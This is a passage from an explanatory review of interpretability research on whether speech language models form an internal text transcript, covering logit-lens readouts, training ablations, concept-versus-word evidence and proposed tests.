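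Training still uses transcripts, because interleaving requires knowing when each word starts and ends. To get these timings, Maimon and colleagues ran a version of Whisper over about 84,000 hours of real speech and 30,000 hours of synthetic stories. In each interleaved sequence, they replaced runs of about ten words with speech units until roughly 30% of the words were speech, and left the rest as text.

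When a sequence switches from speech to text, the model has to predict the next written word from the preceding speech. Training doesn't directly reward it for transcribing the word it has just heard, because no word appears in both forms. If the current word is still readable inside the model, the model has learned to transcribe it without being directly trained to.

### Three readouts and one score

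Besides the logit lens, Sternberg and colleagues used two other methods to look for the current word. The *latent lens* compares speech with writing inside the same model. For each word, the researchers ran the model on written sentences containing it and averaged the hidden states at each layer. If t is that average and h is the hidden state at some point in a recording, the latent lens ranks words by cosine similarity:

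similarity = h·t / (‖h‖ ‖t‖)

A high value means that hearing the word puts the network in much the same state as reading it.

They also trained a linear probe for each layer on 5 million labelled positions in recorded speech. Each probe's possible outputs are the 10,000 most common text tokens plus the test words.

All three methods use the same score. Let D be the set of test words, S(w) the positions that word w occupies in the recording, and y(w) the first text token of that word. Then

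Recall@k = (1/|D|) × (number of words w in D for which y(w) ranks among the top k at some position in S(w) and some layer)

A typical word in the test recordings spans six speech tokens, and the Llama model has 28 layers, so each word has roughly 170 chances to appear in a top-ten list. The control for chance matches uses 20 words of similar frequency for each spoken word.

The main test set has 282 short prompts with a single correct completion, such as "The color of grass is" and "People use eyes to". A speech synthesiser read them aloud. Sternberg and colleagues also tested 2,100 natural recordings from seven collections, including audiobooks, TED talks and parliamentary speeches.

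### Where the words appear

The table gives Recall@10 for the current word, in per cent, for three models that all started from text models.

| Model and share of interleaved data | Recordings | Logit lens | Latent lens | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, one-third (official) | Synthetic prompts | 61.9 | 68.1 | 87.7 |
| Llama 3B, one-third (official) | Natural speech | 71.7 | 40.3 | 89.4 |
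| Llama 3B, two-thirds | Synthetic prompts | 49.0 | 71.9 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3B, two-thirds | Natural speech | 57.7 | 51.7 | 87.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, one-third | Synthetic prompts | 32.9 | 58.7 | 87.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, one-third | Natural speech | 40.8 | 43.6 | 88.0 |

The control words scored 6 to 16% with the latent lens and 3 to 13% with the probes, so chance explains only a small part of these results. Because the two methods fail in different ways, their agreement is useful evidence.

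Five of the seven collections also supplied speech for training the models, so natural speech is not a fully independent test. But the models' prior exposure to these collections does not appear to explain the results. With the latent lens, the official model scored highest on the two collections that were not in its training data (76% on VCTK and 68% on Flickr8k). It scored lowest on two that were included, the Spoken Wikipedia Corpus (25%) and the parliamentary speeches of VoxPopuli (26%).

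#### From speech to text and back

Sternberg and colleagues used the logit lens to compare the total probability of all text tokens with that of all speech units at each layer. In the official Llama model, speech units dominate up to about layer 2, text tokens dominate from there to layer 25, and speech units dominate again from layer 26 onward. When the input is written text, text tokens dominate throughout. The vocabulary contains far more text tokens than speech units, which could inflate their total, but the pattern also held when the researchers counted only the 200 most probable tokens.

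In Ultravox, Billa found the clearest text in the last layers, where it may have been a prediction of the next written token. In the Llama speech model, the text signal has faded by the last layers, where the model is preparing a speech unit. The logit lens also recovers 61.9% of current words from the official model but only 23.9% of next words, so predictions of upcoming text cannot account for most of the readings.

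The text appears early enough for later layers to use it, but most words are readable in only a few layers in a row. Of the words that the logit lens recovers, 38% stay in the top ten for at least five consecutive layers and 17% for at least ten. Within a layer, a recovered word usually appears at only one or two of its positions.

Words tend to become readable as the speaker finishes them. Recall@10 is 9% at the first position of each word and 34% at the last. In a recording of the single word "Pakistan", the lens gives "pack" and later "istan". "Teacher" starts as "tea" and then becomes "teach". The model can also settle on the wrong word, as when "lime" appears first as "lie" and then as "line". These partial and wrong readings resemble the spoken word in sound, not in meaning, which suggests that the model builds the text from the sounds it has received so far.

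### Which training choices matter?

To find out what causes the effect, Sternberg and colleagues trained seven variants of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, keeping the architecture and number of training steps the same but varying the starting weights and the mixture of data. They then applied the logit lens to the synthetic prompts. In the table, "answer" means the unspoken word that correctly completes the prompt, and all scores are percentages.

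| Starting weights | Training data | Current word, top 1 | Current word, top 10 | Current word, top 30 | Next word, top 10 | Answer, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text model | One-third interleaved (official model) | 37.2 | 61.9 | 73.8 | 23.9 | 41.6 |
| Text model | One-third interleaved | 32.7 | 48.8 | 61.6 | 15.3 | 26.4 |
| Text model | Two-thirds interleaved | 27.3 | 49.1 | 65.0 | 15.8 | 24.0 |
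| Text model | Five-sixths interleaved | 0.0 | 2.7 | 17.0 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| Text model | Speech and text, not interleaved | 0.2 | 3.8 | 18.9 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Text model | Speech only | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random | Speech and text, not interleaved | 0.0 | 5.8 | 25.3 | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| Random | One-third interleaved | 0.0 | 2.2 | 15.6 | 5.8 | 7.2 |

The official model and its replication use the same recipe but differ by 13 points, which may be because the official model was trained on more tokens. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so the compute that Maimon and colleagues report for the official model implies about 3 billion tokens. The replication used 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens for 20,000 steps, or about 1.3 billion. If anything, more training at this scale made the text easier to read.

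Raising the interleaved share from one-third to two-thirds barely changed Recall@10. At five-sixths, the signal nearly vanished, and the lens never ranked the correct word first.

The next row isolates the effect of interleaving. This model started from the same text weights and was trained on both speech and text, but never in the same sequence. Its Recall@10 was 3.8%, compared with 48.8% with one-third interleaving. A shared vocabulary is therefore not enough for the model to connect speech and text tokens in this way.

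When a text model was further trained on speech alone, which is the TWIST recipe, almost no internal transcript was visible through the lens. Starting from a text model is therefore not sufficient either, possibly because speech-only training doesn't require the model to keep its text vocabulary usable.

The model in the last row differs from the replication only in its starting weights, and its Recall@10 was 2.2% instead of 48.8%. The scores are all consistent with a test set of 640 words, so 2.2% would be 14 words. Even these may not be transcription, because both randomly initialised models scored higher for the next word than for the current one, the reverse of the pattern in the models with a strong signal. The two models may favour common words such as "the" and "of", which appear often in the prompts.

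In these experiments, the effect needed both a pretrained text model and interleaved data. This also helps explain the adapter-based models, which contain a pretrained text model too and whose training connects speech to text by other means. Adapters and interleaving may be two ways of making that connection. If so, a company would not avoid latent transcription just by replacing the adapter with speech tokens.

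### How far can the ablation be trusted?

The biggest weakness of the comparison is that it relies only on the logit lens, which can miss words that probes recover. On the synthetic prompts, the lens recovered about half as many words from the Qwen model as from the official Llama model (32.9% against 61.9%), but the probes recovered nearly the same share from both (87.1% against 87.7%). The lens recovered fewer words from the Qwen model because their format matched the output vocabulary less closely.

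A model in the ablation with a Recall@10 of 2% could still represent nearly every spoken word in a form that the lens misses. The ablation shows which training choices make words readable *as text*, which is what latent transcription means here, but it does not show that the other models fail to identify the words. Running the latent lens and the probes on all eight models would show whether they do.

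#### The collapse at five-sixths

Nobody has explained the drop in Recall@10 between two-thirds and five-sixths interleaving. Sternberg and colleagues suggest that too much interleaving may shift the training distribution or leave the model with too few purely spoken and purely written sequences. But the share of such sequences only falls from a third to a sixth, while Recall@10 falls from 49.1% to 2.7%. The table has only one model per setting, so an unusual training run could also explain the drop.

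The result deserves a follow-up either way. Sternberg and colleagues report that all their models performed as expected on standard speech benchmarks, with the randomly initialised and non-interleaved ones scoring below the rest. If the five-sixths model did as well as the other interleaved models, it handled spoken language without text that the lens could detect. That would be evidence against the idea that these models need a written transcript.

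#### Would random weights catch up?

The randomly initialised models each have about 3 billion parameters and were trained on only 1.3 billion tokens of all kinds, whereas the others started with what Llama had already learned from text. With so little training, the randomly initialised models had barely learned to handle text and could not be expected to convert speech into it.

A much longer experiment suggests that this is a real concern. *Spirit LM* (Nguyen, Muller and colleagues, 2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, about 75 times as many as each variant in the ablation. In one test, each model received the spoken start of a short story and had to pick which of two written endings fitted it, so guessing would score 50%. Models trained on interleaved data scored 88.6% when they started from Llama 2 and 88.1% when they started from random weights. A model that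 started from Llama 2 but had no interleaved data scored 71.9%.

So with enough interleaved training, a randomly initialised model linked speech to text almost as well as one initialised from a text model. The starting weights mattered much more for knowledge. On MMLU, a written exam with four options per question, the randomly initialised model scored 25.8%, close to guessing, while the one that started from Llama 2 scored 36.9%. These results measure behaviour, so they don't show whether the randomly initialised model also holds readable text in its middle layers. The 71.9% figure may also be unreliable, because 11 of the 13 scores in its row are identical to another model's in the same table, which looks like a copying error.

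Nguyen and colleagues also found independent evidence for the role of interleaving. They compared Spirit LM's hidden states for spoken and written versions of the same words. The similarity rose between layers 2 and 20 when the training included interleaved data, but this alignment was absent without it.

Smaller experiments also found a benefit from starting with a text model's weights. Maimon and colleagues trained interleaved models of 0.5 billion parameters, both from scratch and from a text model. The gap in prediction error narrowed as training went on, although text initialisation still clearly helped on language tasks. The ablation therefore shows that text initialisation was necessary within a small training budget, but it may be less necessary in longer runs.

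### Do models with more readable text know more?

If a voice model draws on knowledge learned from text, better internal transcription might help it retrieve facts. Sternberg and colleagues tested this by giving each model pairs of spoken statements, such as "The color of a banana is yellow" and the same sentence ending in "red". A model scored a point for each pair in which it assigned the true statement a higher probability.

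They then compared these scores with the models' Recall@10, using Spearman's rank correlation. If n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's rank on one measure and its rank on the other, then, when there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The rank correlation with factual knowledge was 0.70 for current-word recall (p = 0.005) and 0.65 for next-word recall (p = 0.012). A value of 1 means that both measures rank the models in the same order, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. Judging by the p-values, the analysis covered 14 models.

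These models differ in size, starting weights, training data and compute, and any of these could improve both scores. For example, a model that starts from random weights lacks factual knowledge because it was trained on very little text, and it also shows little readable text. The correlation would appear even if the transcript contributed nothing to the answers. It would be more informative to compare models with the same starting weights and data, or to strengthen the transcript inside one model and check whether its answers improved. Sternberg and colleagues leave this kind of causal test to future work.

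The unspoken answers hint that the text is more than a leftover from text pretraining. In the official model, the correct answer was among the top ten text tokens for 41.6% of prompts, even though the model would have to deliver it as speech. The answer seems to appear as text before the model converts it to sound. But this does not mean that the model completes a transcript before consulting it, as the lack of a fixed order between transcription and prediction already suggested.

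### Words that become readable while a model listens

The models in the ablation handle a single sequence of tokens. PersonaPlex, a full-duplex model, receives the user's speech as codec tokens in one stream while it produces text and audio for its own speech in another. The user's words never appear as text in either stream. During the user's turn, PersonaPlex stays silent and its text output is mostly padding.

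*Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* applies the logit lens to PersonaPlex during these silences. One user asked, "How does water treatment make tap water safe to drink in modern cities?" The middle layers gave "water" around "tap"; "quality", "safe" and "tastes" around "water"; and "drink" around "to". The last layers still gave the model's own silent output. As in the Llama speech model, the readable words appear in the middle layers, and the last layers are devoted to the output.

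This extends the finding to another kind of speech token, but the evidence about words consists of examples. The study's numerical measure, averaged over 100 recordings, is the probability that a hidden state assigns to the user's next *audio* token. It shows that the middle layers follow the user's speech, but not how often they hold the right word as text. PersonaPlex also has to write text for its own replies, so written words are clearly useful to it. The researchers did not vary its training, so they cannot tell whether the internal transcript comes from that requirement, text pretraining or something else.

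The study does include a causal experiment on listening. When a user interrupts PersonaPlex mid-sentence, the middle layers take about 0.6 seconds to switch from its own speech to the user's. The researchers asked questions whose first word was essential, such as "Submarine flies in the clouds, right?" PersonaPlex mentioned the first word in 74% of its replies when it had been silent, but in only 40% when the question interrupted it.

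They then subtracted the average hidden state during speaking from the average during listening, and added a multiple of the difference at one layer as the interruption began. The rate went back up to 72%, and correct answers rose from 28% to 45%, so the model's internal listening state affects what it takes in. But the added vector encodes listening in general rather than any particular word, so the experiment does not test whether PersonaPlex relies on text.

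### Building a text stage on purpose

Chou, Zhou and Livescu (2026), in *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions*, train a model to use text internally. Their model, TGSLM, starts from the text model Qwen3 and takes in a spoken prompt without a transcript. To continue it, the model writes each new word as text and then speaks it:

speech heard → word 1 as text → word 1 as speech → word 2 as text → word 2 as speech → …

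The model generates this text as tokens, so researchers don't have to decode it from hidden states. The text includes only the words the model is about to speak, not the words it has heard.

Because TGSLM makes text predictions, Chou and colleagues can train them to match those of the original text model. A frozen copy of Qwen3 reads the correct transcript and gives a probability for every possible next token y. The speech model hears the recording, and its training penalises the difference between the two distributions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

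KL = Σ p_text(y) log [p_text(y) / p_speech(y)]

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and the result is zero when the two models agree exactly. A weight λ sets how much this counts relative to ordinary text prediction:

total loss = (1 − λ) × text loss + λ × KL + speech loss

Ultravox's training relies on a similar idea, but Ultravox outputs only text. A model that outputs only speech units has no text distribution to match, so TGSLM's written words are useful.

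The researchers measured the quality of the spoken continuations by transcribing them and using another text model to calculate the transcripts' perplexity, which is lower when the words are more predictable. Real continuations scored 43.8. A speech-only model scored 151.7, TGSLM scored 58.9, and TGSLM with matching and extra training on written text scored 51.0. An ordinary interleaved model scored 164.1, no better than the speech-only model, but it was trained on about half as much speech per step.

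#### Does it help to transcribe the prompt?

Chou and colleagues also trained a version of TGSLM that writes down each word of the prompt after hearing it, which amounts to an explicit internal transcript. Its perplexity was slightly worse, at 62.2. They conclude that most of the benefit doesn't require recovering the prompt's text, and that predicting future words as text matters more.

TGSLM may already form an adequate latent transcript, so that writing it out adds nothing, or it may not need a transcript at all. A logit lens analysis could help decide between these explanations. A related comparison shows that transcript quality matters. A model given the correct transcript of the prompt along with the audio scored 40.7, while one given Whisper's transcript scored 57.1, about the same as TGSLM with no transcript. Part of TGSLM's difficulty may therefore be identifying the words correctly.

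Even with a text stage, much of the text model's knowledge was inaccessible through spoken prompts. On Known-1000, a set of factual sentences to complete, the largest TGSLM model gave the right answer at least once in five attempts for 37.9% of spoken prompts. The text model it started from reached 86.6% with written prompts. Other models that train without text scored under 6%.

The text stage did not remove the speaker's delivery. In one test, a happy, sad or angry voice spoke neutrally worded prompts, and a classifier judged the emotion in the model's spoken continuation. Chance accuracy was one third. The continuation matched the prompt's emotion in 57.7% of cases for TGSLM, 57.4% after training to match the text model, and 55.9% for the speech-only model, with differences within the margin of error. TGSLM writes every word before speaking it but can still draw on the original audio,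 so a text stage can exist without the text-first claim being true. However, the test covered only how the continuation sounded, so the emotion might not have influenced which words the model chose.

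## Is the internal representation a transcript, or a concept that words happen to name?

The logit lens can only output vocabulary tokens, whatever a hidden state contains. If it outputs "doctor" while someone is talking, the hidden state may record that the speaker said "doctor", or it may represent the idea of a doctor, with "doctor" as the closest available token. In the second case, the speaker might have said "physician" or the French "médecin".

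A transcript keeps the exact words in order, so a monitor could quote from it, while a concept keeps the meaning but may lose the wording. Experiments on text models give good reason to think that middle layers represent concepts. The experiments on audio are less decisive, because many use recordings that contain no words. They show that the hidden states hold more than a transcript, but they don't rule one out.

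### Why text models suggest concepts

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, studied Llama-2, a text model whose training data was about 90% English. They gave it lists of French, German or Russian words with their Chinese translations, and left the last translation for the model to fill in. When the last word was the French "fleur", the model correctly answered with the Chinese word for "flower", but the logit lens showed the English "flower" in earlier layers. In the largest version of Llama-2, the lens showed nothing relevant in the first 40 of 80 layers. English words dominated from layer 41 to 70, and Chinese words after that.

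It would be natural to conclude that Llama-2 translates into English, works in English and then translates again. But Wendler and colleagues also measured how much of each hidden state the lens can see. If h is the hidden state and u is the output vector of a token, then

token energy² = (average of cos²(h, u) over all tokens) / (average of cos²(u, u′) over all pairs of tokens)

A typical token's own vector would score 100%. Hidden states scored about 20% in the middle layers and about 30% at the final layer. Most of each hidden state therefore lay in directions that have little to do with choosing the next token. Wendler and colleagues concluded that the middle layers represent concepts, which lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because so much of the model's training data was in English.

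*Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) tested this by activation patching. The smallest Llama-2 translated "book" from German into Italian in one run and "lemon" from French into Chinese in another. The researchers copied the hidden state at the last position from the first run into the second, one layer at a time. When they copied it at layers 0 to 11, the model still wrote "lemon" in Chinese. At layers 12 to 16 it wrote "limone", the Italian for lemon, and from layer 17 onward it wrote "libro", the Italian for book. The output language changed at an earlier layer than the concept, so one could change without the other.

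They then averaged the hidden states for one concept across several languages and had the model translate the average. The translations improved, whereas the average should have been a useless mixture if each state held a word in a particular language. This is strong evidence for shared concepts, although the task involved only single words. These models still contain plenty of information about language, and *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) reports that language-specific features are represented "everywhere".

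### From languages to sounds

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, extend the idea to other kinds of input. They propose that a model places inputs with similar meanings close together, whether they arrive as English, Chinese, computer code, images or sound. If x and y mean the same thing in two different forms, and z is an unrelated input in the same form as y, then the hypothesis predicts

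similarity(h(x), h(y)) > similarity(h(x), h(z))

They also propose that the readable words come from the main language of a model's training data. When Llama-3 read Chinese text, the lens favoured English continuations from about layer 17 until almost the end. When Baichuan-2, a mostly Chinese model, read English, the middle layers favoured Chinese. BLOOM, trained on a more balanced mixture, showed no dominant language in its middle layers but still placed translations close together. The shared representation therefore doesn't seem to depend on having a readable language.

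Wu and colleagues tested audio with SALMONN, using 1,000 short clips with labels such as "duck quacking". In the middle layers, the hidden states for a clip were closer to those for its own label than to those for other labels. They also played the model animal sounds and asked whether the animal was a mammal. Before it answered, they added the difference between two word vectors, such as "frog" minus "dog", to its hidden states. The more strongly they applied this change, the more the answer shifted towards the one for the new animal.

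Readable words inside an audio model are not enough to show that it transcribes, since the model can also name sounds that contain no words, such as a quack. But Wu and colleagues did not test speech, where a model could both transcribe the words and name what they refer to.

### Words a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) propose an account of what readable words do. They borrow from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain makes a small part of its activity available to many processes at once, including speech and deliberate reasoning. They looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models.

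Their tool, the Jacobian lens, asks which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to say, now or later. For each layer they calculated

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

across 1,000 text passages. Here h(t) is the hidden state at position t, and h_final(t′) is the last layer's hidden state at the same or a later position. The readout is then softmax(W · norm(J·h)). The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves h unchanged.

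The readable part was small but influential. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it typically made up only 6–7% of the variance in a concept's representation. The researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then replaced that concept inside the model with another. Making the swap in the readable part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they made it in the rest of the representation.

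Another experiment shows that a model can use information that isn't readable as a word. When the model read a story set in the past, the word "past" appeared in the readout if the researchers had first asked when the events took place. It never appeared when they had asked only for the next word, even though the model continued the story in the right tense. A voice model's readout for the same spoken sentence might therefore contain different words depending on the instructions that came before it.

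In a summary of this research, Anthropic reports that Claude can still recall simple facts when it is unable to use its workspace. So when a speech model answers the spoken prompt about the capital of the United Kingdom, a readable "London" in the middle of the model may not be what produced the answer. However, the experiments used Claude and did not involve speech.

### What is readable inside Qwen3-Omni?

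*Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* looks for this kind of workspace in Qwen3-Omni, an open model from Alibaba whose audio encoder passes vectors to a 48-layer language model. The researchers applied the ordinary logit lens at the audio positions and treated layers 17 to 38 as the workspace, based on the proportions Gurnee and colleagues found in text models.

The main test used multiple-choice questions about 140 clips, 83 of sounds and 57 of speech. The option whose first token ranked highest anywhere in the audio counted as the lens's answer. The researchers then replaced the recording with silence or with a different clip from the same category, but kept the written question the same. The table gives accuracy in per cent, balanced so that always picking the same answer position scores 25.

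| Layers | Real clip | Silence | Mismatched clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (0–16) | 41.0 | 38.0 | 31.8 |
| Middle (17–38) | 40.0 | 21.8 | 32.2 |
| Late (39–47) | 48.9 | 34.7 | 26.3 |

In the middle layers, the real clip scored higher than both silence (p < 0.0001) and the mismatched clip (p = 0.015), so the sound affects which answer is readable. The evidence that the middle layers are special is weaker. The gap between real audio and silence is large there because the score for silence drops, while the score for real audio barely changes. Silent clips also took up fewer audio positions, which left fewer places where the lens could pick up the answer. Mismatched clips are a fairer comparison because they took up nearly as many positions as the real ones. The gap between real and mismatched clips was about the same in the early and middle layers (9.2 and 7.8 points) and much larger in the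 late ones (22.6).

Silence scored 38% in the early layers, even though the model had not yet seen the options. The audio comes before the written question, and each position can only use information from earlier ones. The lens probably favours some answer words regardless of the input, and the swap exposes this bias.

The effect is also modest. With real audio, the correct answer's median rank was 2,297th out of 152,064 tokens, so someone reading the top of the list would usually not see it. The study's clearest examples are therefore atypical, and the researchers describe them as curated.

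#### Chinese words for English recordings

Across a larger set of 948 clips, 38.5% of the top-ranked words in the middle layers were Chinese and 52.6% were English, even though the recordings and questions were in English. A literal transcript of English speech would not contain Chinese. The Chinese words also fit what was playing. The Chinese word for "music" ranked first somewhere in 30% of music clips but only 6% of the others, so it was not just a token that appears everywhere.

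This is good evidence that the model represents some sounds as concepts. It is weaker evidence about speech, because the figure pools all 948 clips, and 338 of them were music. A model that names a melody in Chinese might still represent English speech as English words.

The percentage also depends on the method. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) compared ways of identifying the language of a hidden state in up to 12 text models. The logit lens gave much more weight to English than did a method that compares the hidden state with typical states for each language. The two methods often disagreed about the same state, and Bayazit and colleagues say there is no ground truth to decide between them. The 38.5% figure therefore describes the lens's output, not the share of Qwen3-Omni's processing that happens in Chinese.

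#### The Nixon clip

In the most striking example, a recording contains a question about which president was forced to resign. Asked to transcribe it, Qwen3-Omni produced only a few garbled characters. Asked to describe it, the model mentioned a president and politicians but no scandal. However, the lens showed "water" and "gate" at neighbouring positions inside the network, along with "scandal", "president" and "Nixon". The researchers argue that the model inferred these concepts, because it could not have taken them from its own transcript.

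A simpler explanation is that the speaker said "Watergate". Qwen3-Omni's vocabulary has no single token for that word, so a transcript would have to split it into pieces, such as "water" followed by "gate". There is no obvious reason for a concept of the scandal to appear as those two pieces in spoken order. The researchers acknowledge that a failed transcription does not prove that nobody spoke the words. A person could settle this by listening to the recording. Until someone does, the clip is at least as good an example of latent transcription as of inference.

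The researchers are more cautious about a clip on the Kennedy assassination. "Assassination" was readable in the middle layers, but it also appeared in the model's own transcript, so they do not count it as inferred. The best evidence that the representation holds concepts comes from recordings without speech. For a recording of a skateboard rolling past, the lens showed the Chinese words for "rolling", then "skateboard", and briefly "skiing", a related sport.

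#### Does the model use what the lens finds?

An activation patching test used ten clips that the model answered correctly with the audio and incorrectly with the audio blanked out. The researchers copied the hidden states at the audio positions from the run with audio into the run with blanked audio. Copying the early layers restored the correct answer for all ten clips, and copying the middle layers restored it for nine. Copying the late layers restored it for none, so by that stage the answer no longer depended on the audio positions.

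The model therefore uses information from the audio, but the copied states could hold words, concepts and tone of voice. A more informative test would copy only the direction for a particular word and check whether the answer changes to match that word.

The researchers also removed one layer at a time and measured accuracy on 40 clips. Removing the first layer lowered accuracy by 65 percentage points, but removing any layer between the first and the last lowered it by at most 10. If Qwen3-Omni has a transcription stage, that stage does not seem to depend on any single middle layer.

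### Information about how people speak

A concept could include things that no transcript records, such as the speaker's mood. To look for these, the Qwen3-Omni researchers had the model caption each clip without mentioning emotion, then answer the same question once from the recording and once from the caption. In one clip of a sarcastic speaker, "frustration" was readable with the recording but not with the caption. On 27 clips where the two runs disagreed, the speaker's correct role, such as priest, was readable for 88.9% with the recording and 70.4% with the caption.

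These numbers probably overstate the role of delivery. Selecting clips on which the runs disagreed favours large differences. A caption can also leave out words as well as tone, so the recording may have helped because it contained the missing words. An accurate transcript would be a better words-only baseline than a caption.

Yang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *AudioLens*, studied such attributes more directly in three open models. They played a clip, gave the model a written prompt such as "The speaker's gender is", and applied the logit lens at "is". They used 500 clips for each attribute. To summarise where the correct answer became readable, they averaged the layer numbers, giving more weight to layers where the lens did better:

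critical layer = Σ(s × layer) / Σs

Here s is the amount by which the lens's accuracy at a layer exceeds 1.2 times chance. The table gives the models' accuracy in per cent, followed by the critical layer.

| Model | Gender (chance: 50) | Language (12.5) | Emotion (20) | Animal (11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeSTA2 | 85.0 / 23.9 | 91.5 / 26.2 | 33.5 / 28.8 | 18.7 / 27.5 |
| Qwen-Audio | 67.5 / 25.6 | 88.7 / 28.0 | 43.2 / 30.9 | 68.2 / 29.0 |
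| Qwen2-Audio | 86.2 / 24.4 | 90.5 / 28.6 | 64.4 / 29.9 | 88.8 / 28.2 |

All three models could usually identify the speaker's gender, which a transcript rarely reveals. Emotion was harder to identify and became readable in later layers than the other attributes. When a model got an attribute wrong, the right answer was often more readable in the middle layers than in the final ones, so the later layers had lost some of that information.

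The prompt asks for the attribute, so the word at "is" may simply be the answer the model is about to give. It doesn't show that the model labels every voice as male or female while listening. In a more revealing experiment, Yang and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to the audio, so it could get information about the audio only through earlier words in the prompt. Accuracy fell sharply in most cases. The models were therefore retrieving the attribute directly from the audio positions when they answered, so those positions must have held information about the voice as well as the words. The results for DeSTA2 are harder to interpret because it also receives a written transcript, which the researchers blocked too.

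### Do spoken facts follow the same path as written ones?

If a model turned speech into text and then treated it like any other text, it should look up facts in the same way for both. Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, tested this in Spirit LM, the speech-token model built on Llama 2. They used a method called causal tracing, which is a form of activation patching. They took prompts such as "The capital of Italy is", added noise to the subject ("Italy") so that the model lost the answer, and then restored the original hidden state at one place. The effect of restoring it is

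indirect effect = P(correct answer after restoring) − P(correct answer with noise)

A large value means the restored state helps the model recall the fact. With written prompts, Spirit LM behaved almost exactly like the original Llama 2, with strong effects around the subject. With spoken prompts, the effects were far weaker and more spread out, although some effect remained around the subject. The researchers tested each form, written or spoken, using only facts the model answered correctly in that form, so missing knowledge does not explain the difference.

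This counts against the simplest version of the text-first account, in which speech becomes text early on and is then processed in the same way as written text, but there are other possible explanations. A spoken name is usually spread over more tokens than a written one, so restoring a single state may bring back less of it. The speech was synthetic, and Whisper got 19% of its words wrong, which suggests that some names were unclear. Modica and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the weak transfer comes from experimental noise or from how the model links speech and text. They did not check whether Spirit LM had a readable transcript. It would be useful to trace the same facts in a model where the spoken words are clearly readable.

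### Does the model reason over text?

A text model starts with tokens, but by the middle layers its hidden states behave more like concepts, so even a text model doesn't seem to reason over written words all the way through. "Reasoning over text" can therefore mean, at most, that speech reaches the same internal representations as writing. It could get there by first being converted into words, or it could go directly from sound to meaning. Similar hidden states for a spoken and a written sentence would be consistent with either route.

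Some evidence points to a stage where the model represents words. For example, the Llama speech model that Sternberg and colleagues studied pieced together "Pakistan" from its sound. But Qwen3-Omni can name a lion from its roar and Qwen2-Audio can usually identify a speaker's gender, and neither task requires a transcript.

Most plausibly, these models recover words when the audio contains them and represent other features of the sound in the same hidden states. If so, the text-first claim is wrong as a general description, because the models also use information beyond the text when a question requires it. The claim may still be nearly right for questions that depend only on the words.

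A monitor could use a list of readable concepts to find an inference that no transcript contains. But it could not rely on the list as a record of what the user said, because a word on it may instead be something the model inferred or a passing association.

### Which predictions would separate the two readings?

Four kinds of test could distinguish a transcript from a concept in a model whose hidden states are open to inspection.

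| Test | If the model holds a transcript | If it holds a concept |
|---|---|---|
| Homophones: one recording that could be "flour" or "flower", placed after a sentence about baking | Both spellings are readable | "Flour" is readable, along with related words such as "bread" |
| Misheard words | Errors sound like the spoken word | Errors are close to it in meaning |
| Exact wording: "doctor" or "physician" | The readout follows the speaker's choice | The readouts are much the same |
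| Language: French speech played to a mostly English model | French words | English words |

The homophone test needs care because a good transcriber also uses context and might write only "flour". Researchers should also use the same recording of the word in both contexts, because *Letters hide the truth from our eyes* (2026) reports that English homophones differ in pronunciation, and a model might otherwise tell them apart by sound. Words with one spelling and two meanings, such as "bank", avoid the spelling problem, since a transcript would be the same for both meanings, while a concept should bring up "money" in one case and "river" in the other.

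Existing results on misheard words give evidence for both answers. The Llama speech model substituted words that sound similar, such as "line" for "lime", whereas the Whisper-based models that Ògúnrèmí and colleagues examined could substitute words with related meanings, such as "Sunday" for "Tuesday". The answer may therefore depend on the model's design, so a result from one kind of model may not apply to another.

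Exact wording would be the easiest to test with existing data. The unrelated control words that Sternberg and colleagues used rule out chance, but not the possibility that the model represents only concepts. Using synonyms as controls would show whether the model had kept "physician" or only the idea of a doctor. Asking the model to repeat the sentence would not show this, because it could go back to the audio for the wording, as the models in *AudioLens* did for gender and emotion.

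The encoder matters as much as the language model in the language test, because Whisper also learned to translate, so English words inside a model with a Whisper encoder might come from the encoder. A speech-token model whose encoder never learned to translate would give a cleaner result. Researchers should also run the same sentences through the model as text. If written French produces just as many English words in the middle layers, the English comes from how the language model handles French in general, and the test cannot show whether the model transcribed the speech first.

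## Would training on far more audio remove the text stage?

If models convert speech to text internally because they were trained on too little speech, the internal text should fade as developers add audio. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by adding audio to one model's training and checking whether the words stay readable. Indirect evidence suggests that more audio alone would not remove the text. The open models trained on the most audio start from text models, and their developers train them on transcripts as well as recordings. Internal text is certain to disappear only if a developer trains a model without any text. The financial technology company Block says it did this with Dessa, a voice model it announced in October 2026.

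### Why the text might stay

Writing contains far more of what people know than recorded speech does, and it takes fewer tokens. *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2026) divides speech into 100 tokens per second, while a transcript of the same second takes about four. A model trained on both will therefore see most facts in writing and learn to recall them from written words. It could also learn a separate route from sound to each fact, but it would have far fewer examples to learn from, and connecting sounds to words it has already learned is easier. The semantic hub hypothesis leads to the same expectation, since it holds that a model's readable words come from the main language of its training data. Extra audio could even strengthen the text stage if it comes with transcripts, because the model would get more practice at matching sounds to words.

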